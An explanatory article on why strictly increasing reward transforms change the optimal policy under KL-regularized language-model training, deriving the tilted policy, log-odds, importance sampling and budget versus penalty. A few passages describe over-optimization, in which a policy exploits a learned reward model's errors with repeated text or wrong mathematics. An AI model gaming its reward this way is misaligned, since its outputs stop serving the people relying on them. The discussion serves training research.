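# Why monotone reward transforms change stochastic and KL-regularized policy optima

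## Rewards, rankings and policies that choose at random

A reward function gives every possible output of a system a number, with higher numbers for better outputs. A monotone reward transform replaces each number with a strictly increasing function of it, such as its cube or its exponential. This preserves the ranking of outputs, so it does not matter to someone who wants only the single best one. But the goal of language-model training is usually a probability distribution over outputs that earns a high average reward while staying near the distribution from which training began. The best such distribution depends on how far apart the rewards are, and most monotone transforms change it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask whether one monotone transform of a learned reward is better than the others, given that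 they all preserve the preference ranking.

### The objective and its parts

A prompt x is the text that a language model receives, and an output y is the complete text that it returns. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over outputs, and π(y|x) is the probability of output y on prompt x. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model this way. The model builds its output from small pieces of text called tokens, drawing each one at random given those before it, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one output for each prompt.

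The reward r(x,y) scores a complete output. It may come from a program that checks an answer, or from a reward model, a second network that engineers train to predict which outputs people prefer. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers first fit the reward model, then freeze it and adjust the policy to score well on it. Because the policy chooses outputs at random, its score on a prompt x is the expected reward E[r], the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) over all outputs y. Training averages this over prompts.

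The reference policy π_ref is the fixed starting distribution, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, under π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose the reference returns a common output with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. Using natural logarithms, a policy that always returns the common output has a divergence of log(1/0.9), about 0.11. An even split gives about 0.51, and always returning the rare output gives log(1/0.1), about 2.30. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the divergence taken in this direction heavily penalizes a policy for putting substantial probability where the reference puts little. The penalty is infinite if the policy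 gives any probability to an output that has probability zero under the reference.

Put together, the KL-regularized objective is

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the regularization strength β is a positive number that the engineer sets. A large β holds the policy near the reference; a small β lets the reward dominate. In the example, always returning the rare output beats always returning the common one only if its reward is higher by more than about 2.2β. A bare statement that the rare output is better does not settle the matter, because the size of the advantage has to cover a cost. The policy that maximizes the whole objective, the tilted policy, is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), and reward sizes enter that formula directly.

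An older form of the objective uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) under π. It is zero for a deterministic policy and reaches its maximum, log N, when N outputs are equally likely. Now let the reference be uniform over those N outputs, so that π_ref(y|x) = 1/N. Then log(π/π_ref) = log π + log N, and averaging gives KL = log N − H(π). The objective becomes

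E[r] + β·H(π) − β·log N.

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing this expression is equivalent to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses a uniform reference to reproduce the bonus this way. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) notes the same relation and adds that a uniform reference is hard to justify when there are very many possible actions. Text is an extreme case because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so language-model training therefore uses a trained model as its reference.

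### Why training uses the penalty, and when it does not

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list three problems that the KL term is meant to reduce: the model's language drifts away from ordinary text, the model forgets earlier abilities, and the policy over-optimizes the reward. Over-optimization matters most with a learned reward, because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how unpenalized maximization can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert lists symptoms of this over-optimization, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematics that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning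 from human feedback (RLHF), which trains with such reward models, use a KL penalty as of 2026.

Some training for mathematical and other checkable reasoning omits the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for long mathematical reasoning, drops it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Its reward is a rule that returns 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, calls the omission common practice and reports neither over-optimization nor unstable training as a result.

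In *Ring-Zero* (2026), however, which covers reasoning training at the scale of a trillion parameters, removing the penalty made entropy collapse and the reward crash. The two reports are hard to compare because, in the Ring-Zero run, the software that generated outputs and the software that computed updates assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same text. The Olmo 3 recipe corrects for that mismatch by other means, so the penalty may have been correcting a problem in Ring-Zero that Olmo 3 had already addressed. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that unconstrained updates raise the risk of forgetting, but also proves that under a penalty on the full output distribution, the best policy sometimes errs if the reference policy does.

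Without a KL penalty, and with complete freedom to choose the distribution, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because no average can exceed the highest reward in it. With the penalty, a deterministic policy may fail to be optimal, as *Will it Blend?* (2018) shows for a two-action case. If a policy always returns one output, moving a small probability ε to another output that the reference also produces lowers the expected reward by at most ε times the reward gap. It also lowers the KL divergence by roughly ε·log(1/ε). For small enough ε, the reduction in the penalty is larger than the loss in reward, however small β is. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) call KL regularization a prerequisite for optimal policies that are not degenerate.

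A training run can end far from the optimum of its objective. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which a standard training algorithm needs exponentially many steps to get close to the highest reward, with or without the penalty. Implementation choices can also change which objective the run optimizes. Shah and colleagues show that one common way of adding the KL estimate to the training loss contributes a gradient that averages to zero, so the run should behave as if β were zero, whatever its nominal value. Predicting how a reward transform would affect a run therefore requires knowing which objective the run actually optimized.

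### Order and spacing

A reward transform is a function f applied to reward values. Here, f is monotone if it is strictly increasing, so the higher of two rewards is still higher after the transform. A positive affine transform is the special case f(r) = a·r + c with a > 0. It multiplies every gap between rewards by a and shifts the whole scale by c, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

For rewards of 0, 1 and 1.9, the gap between the top two is 0.9 times the gap between the bottom two. The affine transform 10r + 3 gives 3, 13 and 22, which keeps the ratio at 0.9. Squaring, which is strictly increasing for non-negative rewards, gives 0, 1 and 3.61. This preserves the order but raises the ratio to 2.61.

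Economists call the two kinds of content ordinal and cardinal information. Ordinal information is about which outputs are better than which, and every monotone transform preserves it. Cardinal information is about how large the gaps between rewards are relative to one another, and in general only positive affine transforms preserve it. Rewards with only two values, such as those from a correct/incorrect checker, are an exception. With only one gap, there are no relative sizes to change, so every monotone transform of such a reward acts as a positive affine one.

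For a single output, order is enough. The proof takes two lines:

1. If y* has the highest reward, then r(y*) ≥ r(y) for every y, and since f is increasing, f(r(y*)) ≥ f(r(y)) for every y.
2. If r(y) < r(y*), then f(r(y)) < f(r(y*)), so no output that was worse than the best can join it at the top.

The second line requires f to be strictly increasing. Capping rewards at 1, for example, would create ties among outputs with different rewards above 1, so the original best output would no longer be the only optimal one.

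The proof compares outputs one at a time, so it does not extend to policies that choose at random. Those policies are compared by expected reward, and after a transform f this becomes the average of f(r), which in general is not f of the average of r. Suppose a prompt has three outputs: A with reward 1, B with reward 0 and C with reward 1.9. The reference policy returns A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each.

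| Policy | Average reward | Average squared reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 1.90 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| The reference itself | 0.975 | 1.40 | 0 |
| B or C, evenly | 0.95 | 1.805 | 0.69 |

C is the best single output before and after squaring, as the proof guarantees. Below the top row, squaring reverses the whole order. The sure reward of 1 narrowly beats the even chance of 0 or 1.9 before squaring and loses by a wide margin after it. These two policies have the same KL divergence, so the penalty cancels between them at every β, and which one scores higher depends only on the transform. "Always C" heads both columns, but it can still score lower than the other policies once the penalty is included, because its penalty is the largest. At β = 2 its original objective is 1.90 − 2.77 = −0.87, well below the 0.975 of the reference, which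 has no penalty.

Squaring reverses the comparison because it curves upward. The square of the gamble's average is about 0.90, while the average of its squares is 1.805. An upward-curving transform favors policies that spread their probability over very good and very bad outputs, while a downward-curving one, such as the square root, favors policies with steadier results. A positive affine transform is a straight line, so the average of a·r + c is a times the average of r, plus c. It therefore cannot reverse a comparison of expected rewards, although the factor a changes the reward's weight relative to a fixed β.

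Some comparisons between random policies hold under every monotone transform. If one policy is at least as likely as another to reach each reward level, its average is at least as high after any increasing transform. "Always C" meets this condition against every other row of the table. Neither "Always A" nor the even gamble meets it against the other, because A is certain to reach 1 but only the gamble can reach 1.9. Their order therefore depends on how the transform trades off the certainty of 1 against the chance of 1.9.

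Real training still involves such trade-offs without the KL term. The argument for a deterministic optimum assumed that each prompt's distribution could be chosen freely, but a network uses one set of weights for all prompts, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. If a run can gain 1 unit of reward on one prompt only by losing 0.9 on another, a transform that changes the relative sizes of the gain and loss may make the trade unfavorable, even at β = 0.

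A ranking of outputs therefore determines the answer to one problem but not the other, even when both use the same reward model. Anyone who optimizes against a learned reward, or judges whether someone else did so soundly, needs to know whether the method, with the data at hand, uses only the order of the rewards or also their spacing.

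## Computing the optimal policy before and after a transform

For a single prompt, the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution that takes four lines of algebra to derive. The derivation holds for any reward values, so replacing r with f(r) in the solution gives the optimal policy after a transform f.

### Deriving the tilted policy

Fix the prompt x and write π(y) for π(y|x).

1. Both terms of the objective are averages under π, so they combine into one: the average of r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
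2. The reward r(y) equals β·log(exp(r(y)/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The denominator of that fraction does not sum to 1 over the outputs. Call its sum Z, so that Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which does sum to 1.
4. The denominator is then Z·π*(y), and taking Z out of the logarithm gives

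E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on π. The divergence in that term is never negative and is zero only at π = π*, so the tilted policy π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum value is β·log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in much the same way, without calculus. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a formula already known in control theory.

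By the same equation, any other policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) below the optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of shortfall for models that engineers optimize against an easier-to-obtain substitute for the true reward. An unwanted transform is one way a substitute can be wrong, so the same measure applies.

Some training schemes cap the divergence instead of penalizing it, maximizing expected reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below Δ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this problem also has a unique solution, which is again a tilt of the reference, with the cap determining β. They also show that any policy that respects the cap and comes within ε of the best expected reward has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from the tilted policy. When ε is small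 compared with β, a nearly optimal policy must therefore closely resemble π*.

The derivation needs Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that this is automatic if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper bound. There are finitely many texts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary, but in idealized models a transform can remove the optimum. If rewards under the reference follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), Z is finite at every β. After cubing, Z is infinite at every β because exp(r³/β) grows faster than the tail of the bell curve shrinks, so the objective has no maximum. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that an upper bound on the transformed reward is enough to prevent this.

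No transform can make the optimal policy produce outputs that the reference never produces, because the KL penalty on them is infinite. Outputs with very small reference probabilities remain possible but need much higher rewards to become likely. For example, an output with reference probability 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward about 46β higher than that of a near-certain output before the two become equally likely.

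The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood of some evidence given y, and π* is the posterior. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this reading, with "the behavior is optimal" as the evidence. Under this reading, transforming the reward changes the evidence. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the likelihoods by the same factor and leaves the posterior unchanged, while widening the gap between two rewards strengthens the evidence for the better output. But Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihood, so without an independent reason to treat r/β as a log-likelihood, the Bayesian reading gives no reason to prefer r to r².

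### Reward gaps and log-odds

Z is a sum over every possible output, which makes it hard to compute for text. It cancels when one compares two outputs of the same prompt. Dividing π*(y₁) by π*(y₂) and taking logarithms gives

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of y₁ against y₂ under the optimal policy. It equals the log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. A gap of β multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and a gap of 5β multiplies them by about 148. Matrenok and colleagues point out that several training methods use pairs of outputs because Z then cancels and doesn't need to be estimated.

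After a transform, the gap f(r(y₁)) − f(r(y₂)) replaces r(y₁) − r(y₂). Subtracting the original equation from the transformed one cancels the reference term, so the change in log-odds equals the change in the gap divided by β. A transform therefore changes the optimal policy only by changing reward gaps, and a smaller β makes the effect larger. Widening a gap by 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

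Under any strictly increasing transform, the optimal policy raises the odds of the better of two outputs over the worse one, relative to the reference. Unless all rewards are equal, it also raises the probability of the outputs with the highest reward and lowers the probability of those with the lowest. As a consequence, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a learned reward ranks outputs in the true order, the policy that is optimal for it has a higher true expected reward than the reference. The proof assumes that the reference gives every output some probability. The guarantee covers only average reward, and it does not establish how large the improvement is or how far the policy diverges from the reference.

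Outputs in the middle of the ranking can gain or lose probability relative to π_ref. Since π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(f(r(y))/β)/Z, an output gains probability exactly when its transformed reward exceeds β·log Z. That threshold depends on all the transformed rewards, so widening the gap at the top can make a middle-ranked output lose probability when it would otherwise have gained it.

### A worked example

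In this example, three outputs have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r), which is 1, 2.718 and 7.389, gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing these products by their sum, Z = 2.154, gives the optimal policy. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1 and 4, and taking their square roots instead gives 0, 1 and 1.414.

| Rewards used | First output | Second output | Third output | Z |
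|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | – |
| Raw: 0, 1, 2 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 2.154 |
| Squared: 0, 1, 4 | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.794 | 6.875 |
| Square roots: 0, 1, 1.414 | 0.328 | 0.446 | 0.225 | 1.827 |

The third output has the highest reward in every row, but it is the most probable output only under the squared rewards. The second output is the most probable under the raw rewards and the square roots. The optimal policy produces the third output about a third of the time under the raw rewards, about four times in five under the squares, and less than a quarter of the time under the square roots.

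The log-odds equation explains each of these differences. The reference makes the third output a third as likely as the second, so the third becomes more likely than the second only if its transformed reward is higher by more than log 3, about 1.10. The raw gap of 1 is slightly too small, the square-root gap of 0.41 is much too small, and the squared gap of 3 is more than enough. The first and second outputs have transformed rewards of 0 and 1 in all three cases, so the second is always 1.36 times as likely as the first. Their individual probabilities still change because the third output's probability changes.

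The second output has a reward of 1. Under raw rewards, this is above the threshold β·log Z, which is 0.77, so the output's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.379. Squaring the rewards leaves this one at 1 but raises the threshold to 1.93, so the probability instead falls from 0.300 to 0.119.

Someone who wanted the optimum for the raw rewards but got the one for the squared rewards would have a policy that scores 0.43 lower under the original objective. The intended policy scores log 2.154, or 0.77. The policy from the squared rewards has a higher average raw reward, 1.71 against 1.06, but its KL divergence from the reference is 1.37, so it scores only 0.34. The 0.43 gap equals its KL divergence from the intended policy. The reference scores 0.50, so under the original objective, optimizing the squared rewards perfectly is worse than not training at all.

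These policies differ partly because they have moved different distances from the reference. Comparing them at equal divergence is different from comparing them at equal β.

### Very small and very large β

Different increasing transforms lead to the same optimal policy at both extremes of β. Suppose first that there are finitely many outputs and that one of them, y*, is strictly best. By the log-odds equation, the probability of any other output relative to y* contains the factor exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their transformed rewards. Every gap is positive under any increasing transform, so these factors all go to 0 as β goes to 0, and the policy approaches one that always returns y*.

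The transform affects how fast the optimal policy concentrates on the best output y* as β falls, because it changes Δ, the gap between the best and second-best transformed rewards. If the reference gives y* probability p, the total probability of all other outputs is at most ((1 − p)/p)·exp(−Δ/β). In the example, the third output reaches probability 0.99 when β is about 0.51 with squared rewards, 0.18 with raw rewards and 0.073 with square roots.

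A strictly increasing transform can make the gap between the two highest rewards arbitrarily small. For example, the hundredth root turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 1.007. The next table gives the probability of the third output under four transforms.

| β | Squared | Raw | Square root | Hundredth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.116 | 0.110 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.343 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
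| 0.1 | over 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.954 | 0.263 |
| 0.01 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.997 |

Matrenok and colleagues put typical values of β in language-model training at around 0.1 or lower. At β = 0.1, the first three transforms give similar policies in which the best output dominates. With the hundredth root, the second output has a probability of 0.74 and the best one only 0.26. The small-β limit also holds for the hundredth root, but the policy gets close to it only when β is in the thousandths, so the limit doesn't describe the policy at ordinary settings.

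Concentrating the policy on the best output is harder for text, because that output may be very rare under the reference and have a reward barely higher than the runner-up's. With p = 10⁻²⁰ and a gap of 0.01 between the top two rewards, the bound above guarantees a probability of 0.99 for the best output only once β is below about 0.0002. Whether a given β is small therefore depends on the reward gaps and the reference probabilities.

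If several outputs tie for the highest reward, the limit is the reference restricted to those outputs and rescaled to sum to 1. This limit is also the same for every strictly increasing transform, because such transforms neither create nor break ties. A trained network may not reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which each output is either valid or invalid, and argues that a network can learn to repeat one valid output much more easily than it can reproduce the reference's full distribution over valid outputs. When the network cannot represent the ideal limit, a small β therefore pushes it toward a few valid outputs. This is a qualitative prediction about training and does not change the formula for π*.

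Rewards that vary continuously need a different argument, because there is no second-best output and so no top gap. Matrenok and colleagues treat this case for transforms of the quantile reward, which runs from 0 to 1. As β shrinks, only outputs near the top of the scale matter, and a smooth transform is almost a straight line there. Two transforms with different slopes at the top therefore behave like one transform used with two different values of β. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the optimal policies converge once they rescale each β by the slope of its transform at the top. Without the rescaling, if the slopes differ by a factor of two, the KL divergence between the policies approaches about 0.19 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, rather than zero. A transform whose slope is zero at the top belongs to a different class and approaches the limit more slowly.

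At the other extreme, a large β makes every exponent f(r)/β close to zero and every factor exp(f(r)/β) close to 1. Each policy then approaches the reference, whatever the transform, as the first row of the table begins to show. The probability of an output changes by approximately the fraction (f(r) − m)/β, where m is the average of f(r) under the reference. The direction and size of this small change still depend on the transform. The limit holds only for a fixed transform. At β = 10, raising the rewards to the fifth power turns the top reward into 32 and increases the third output's probability to 0.72.

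### Estimating the tilted policy from reference samples

Nobody can list every possible text, but anyone who can sample from the reference can estimate averages under π*:

1. Draw N outputs from π_ref for the prompt and score each one.
2. Give output i the weight exp(f(rᵢ)/β).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all N weights.

A weighted average of any quantity, such as raw reward, length or the share of refusals, then estimates its average under π*. This is self-normalized importance sampling. Dividing the weights by their sum introduces a small bias, which vanishes as N grows. The average of the weights before this division estimates Z. This also makes it possible to estimate the divergence, because KL(π*‖π_ref) is the average of f(r)/β under π* minus log Z. The draws and scores do not depend on f or β, so one batch can be used to estimate the effects of several transforms at several values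 of β before any training.

The weights must be exponentials. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train models on reference samples weighted this way. Their paper, *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, gives an example with two equally likely outputs and rewards of 1 and 0. Using the raw rewards as weights puts all the probability on the first output, while the correct probability at β = 1 is 0.73. More data would not help, because these weights define the wrong target policy. The samples must also come from the reference. If an engineer samples at a different temperature or filters the outputs first, each weight must be multiplied by the output's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it.

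The method becomes unreliable when a few samples have most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when one sample has all the weight. In the three-output example at β = 1, a thousand draws have an effective size of about 560 under raw rewards, 740 under square roots and 157 under squares. Widening the gap between the top two rewards makes the optimal policy more concentrated and harder to estimate from the same draws.

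Shu and colleagues derive a limit on this trade-off for rewards that only mark outputs as correct or incorrect. If the reference is correct with probability p and the target is correct with probability at least 1 − η, the effective size of N draws is at most about N·p/(1 − η)² for any choice of β or f. With p = 0.001 and a target that is correct 95 percent of the time, 10,000 draws have an effective size of at most about 11, which is roughly the number of correct answers among them.

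The problem becomes extreme when the reward distribution has a long upper tail. Suppose rewards under the reference are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.1. Tilting a Gaussian shifts its mean by the variance divided by β, so the optimal policy's average reward is 10 standard deviations above the reference's. The best of a thousand draws is usually only a little over 3 standard deviations above the mean. A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so the estimate will be about 3 instead of 10. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of Z would take on the order of exp(100) samples per prompt, more than 10⁴³.

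Their figure overstates the number of samples needed because it relies on the variance of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) samples are both necessary and sufficient, with a margin that depends on how widely the log-weights vary. Their result also covers self-normalized weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two estimates differ because rare, enormous weights dominate the variance, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. In the Gaussian example the divergence is 50, which requires about exp(50) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ samples, far fewer than 10⁴³ but still infeasible.

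Whether reweighting is feasible can depend on the transform. If f spreads the reference policy's rewards evenly between 0 and 1, as the quantile reward does, then at the same β = 0.1 the effective sample size is about a fifth of N, and a few hundred draws are enough for a reasonable estimate. The two optimal policies differ, so the comparison shows only that β alone does not determine how many samples an estimate needs.

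A high effective sample size does not prove that the estimate is good, because it reflects only the outputs that were sampled. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a reference that usually gives a good answer and occasionally a bad one, together with a reward model that wrongly scores the bad one higher. Suppose the bad answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward 1 unit higher than the good answer's, with β = 0.1. By the log-odds equation, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 96 percent of the time. Yet the probability that 500 reference samples contain no bad answers is 0.61. When that happens, all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 500, its maximum, and the estimated policy looks the same as the reference. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by a variance computed from the same samples.

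Engineers sometimes cap the largest weights to stabilize the estimate. Capping a weight at C is the same as capping the transformed reward at β·log C, so it changes the policy that the weights describe. Shu and colleagues instead move in stages, refreshing the samples by using the current policy as the next reference. Successive tilts multiply, so ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to a single tilt at β = 0.1. In the Gaussian example, each round has a divergence of 0.5, which is small enough for a modest number of samples. Each round requires training an updated model and drawing fresh samples from it.

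## Telling a change of objective from a change of regularization strength

Squaring the rewards in the three-output example widened their range from 2 to 4, which acts much like lowering β, and changed the ratio of the two gaps from 1:1 to 1:3. An engineer can offset the wider range by raising β. Only the change in ratio is a change of objective, because β divides every gap by the same number and so no value of β can restore the original ratio.

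### Rewards that share an optimal policy

Take two rewards, r and r′, and hold β and π_ref fixed. Their optimal policies are identical exactly when

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x),

where b(x) may depend on the prompt but not on the output. The proof uses the log-odds equation in both directions:

1. If r′ = r + b(x), the offset b(x) cancels from the gap between any two outputs of the same prompt. All the log-odds stay the same, and so does the policy.
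2. If the two policies are the same, so are their log-odds for every pair of outputs. The reference terms are equal, so the reward gaps must be equal too: r′(y₁) − r′(y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂). Rearranging gives r′(y₁) − r(y₁) = r′(y₂) − r(y₂). The difference between the two rewards is therefore the same at every output of the prompt, and that common value is b(x).

The result covers outputs with nonzero probability under the reference. The rewards of all other outputs are irrelevant. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the first half of the result and notes that the offset also cancels out of the ranking probabilities in its training objective.

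Now let the engineer retune β to a new value β′. The second step then gives equal ratios, (r′(y₁) − r′(y₂))/β′ = (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β, so the two rewards can share an optimal policy exactly when

r′(x,y) = a·r(x,y) + b(x), with a = β′/β.

The factor a has to be the same for all prompts because they share one β. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves that multiplying both the reward and β by a leaves the policy unchanged for a family of divergences that includes KL. Multiplying the reward by a therefore has the same effect as dividing β by a for every divergence in that family.

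These results compare two given rewards. A transform f is a single function that someone applies to whatever rewards turn up, so one can ask which f are safe for every possible set of rewards, with β retuned each time. Only positive affine functions are. Consider a prompt with outputs of reward 0, 1 and w, where w is any third number. Recovering the original policy requires the transformed gaps to keep their ratio:

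(f(w) − f(0)) / (f(1) − f(0)) = w.

Hence f(w) = f(0) + w·(f(1) − f(0)), a straight line in w with a positive slope. If β has to stay fixed, the slope must be 1, so the only transforms that preserve the optimal policy are f(r) = r + c.

Kallus uses a related argument for functions m that act on reward gaps instead of rewards. The gap from y₁ to y₃ is the sum of the gaps from y₁ to y₂ and from y₂ to y₃, so m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the gaps cover their range densely enough, the only increasing solutions are m(u) = a·u. This argument also needs at least three outputs.

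### Two reward levels and three

If a reward takes only two values, u and v, an increasing transform f changes the gap between them from v − u to f(v) − f(u), which has the same effect as dividing β by the ratio of the new gap to the old one. Exponentiating a correctness checker's 0 and 1 gives 1 and 2.718, so the optimum at β = 1 is the same as the original reward's optimum at β = 0.58. Cubing leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the optimum stays the same. Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap, which halves the effective β.

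Partial credit adds a third reward level, so the shape of the transform starts to matter. Yamashita and colleagues study code generation, where several tests check each program. Engineers can reward a program only for passing every test, or for the fraction of tests it passes. With three tests, cubing that fraction turns rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 into about 0, 0.04, 0.30 and 1. The gap between two passes and three grows from a third of the range to 70 percent. Higher powers bring the reward closer to all-or-nothing. The best programs stay the same, but the optimal policy gives less and less weight to partial solutions relative to complete ones, and retuning β cannot reverse this.

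The two levels must also be the same on every prompt. Suppose prompt A has outputs with rewards 0 and 1, prompt B has outputs with rewards 0 and 3, and the reference policy gives both outputs equal probability on each prompt. At β = 1, the optimal policy returns the higher-reward output with probability 0.73 on A and 0.95 on B. Squaring the rewards changes the gaps from 1 and 3 to 1 and 9. Keeping the same policy then requires β = 1 on A and β = 3 on B, so no single β preserves the policy on both prompts.

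### Offsets that a curved transform brings to life

An offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy when the engineer optimizes r itself, but it can dominate the result under a curved transform. Suppose the three outputs of one prompt have rewards 0, 1 and 2, those of another have 10, 11 and 12, and the reference probabilities are the same as in the three-output example. Optimizing r gives the same policy on both prompts. Squaring changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 4 on the first prompt and 100, 121 and 144 on the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy then returns the best output with probability 0.794 on the first prompt and about 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the second.

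The exponential transform is the clearest example. Since exp(r + b) = exp(b)·exp(r), it turns the offset b(x) into a multiplier, which has the same effect as giving each prompt its own regularization strength, β/exp(b(x)).

Learned rewards often contain such offsets, because comparisons between outputs of the same prompt leave b(x) undetermined. Two reward models can therefore have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularized objective but lead to very different policies after the same nonlinear transform. An engineer can remove the offsets before applying the transform by subtracting a baseline for each prompt, such as the average reward of reference samples. The baseline then becomes part of the objective, since it determines which part of the curve each prompt's rewards fall on.

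### A penalty and a budget

A KL penalty fixes β and lets the divergence vary, whereas a KL budget caps the divergence and adjusts β to satisfy the cap.

Doubling every reward moves the optimal policy farther from the reference under a fixed KL penalty, but doesn't change it under a KL budget. The same policies still meet the budget, and the one with the highest expected reward is still the highest after all the expected rewards double. Kallus proves that the β that meets the budget also doubles.

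This assumes that the budget binds, meaning that the optimal policy uses all of it. If ω(x) is the reference probability of the highest-reward outputs for a prompt, the smallest KL for a policy that returns only those outputs is log(1/ω(x)). In the three-output example, this is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. With a budget at least this large, always returning the third output is allowed and is optimal under every increasing transform, so the order of the rewards is enough to determine the optimum.

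Budgets also differ in whether prompts share them. Yang and colleagues cap the divergence separately for each prompt, while Kallus caps its average over prompts. *ARES* (2025), which presents a training method for models that reason about images and text, also treats the KL term as an average budget. Its controller keeps a running estimate of the divergence and adjusts the penalty coefficient to drive that estimate to the target.

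At β = 1, the divergences on prompts A and B are 0.11 and 0.50, which average 0.31. A shared budget of 0.31 gives the same policy, in which the better output has probability 0.73 on A and 0.95 on B. This policy uses more of the budget on B because doing so raises the average reward. Separate budgets of 0.31 give the better output a probability of 0.87 on both prompts, even though the reward gap on B is three times as large. The average reward is 1.79 with the shared budget and 1.74 with separate ones.

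Squaring the rewards shifts the shared budget further toward B, and the probabilities become 0.61 and 0.98. With separate budgets, both probabilities stay at 0.87, because each prompt in effect has its own β, which adjusts to offset the change in that prompt's only reward gap. The next table lists the reward changes that never alter the optimal policy, assuming that any budget binds.

| Problem | Harmless changes to r(x,y) |
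|---|---|
| KL penalty, β fixed | r + b(x) |
| KL penalty, β retuned | a·r + b(x), one a for all prompts |
| One KL budget shared across prompts | a·r + b(x), one a for all prompts |
| A separate KL budget for each prompt | a(x)·r + b(x) |
| No regularization, free choice of distribution | Any increasing function, possibly different for each prompt |

The fourth row matters for methods that rescale rewards separately for each prompt. This rescaling is harmless when each prompt has its own budget, but it changes the objective under a penalty or a shared budget.

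### Utility and lotteries

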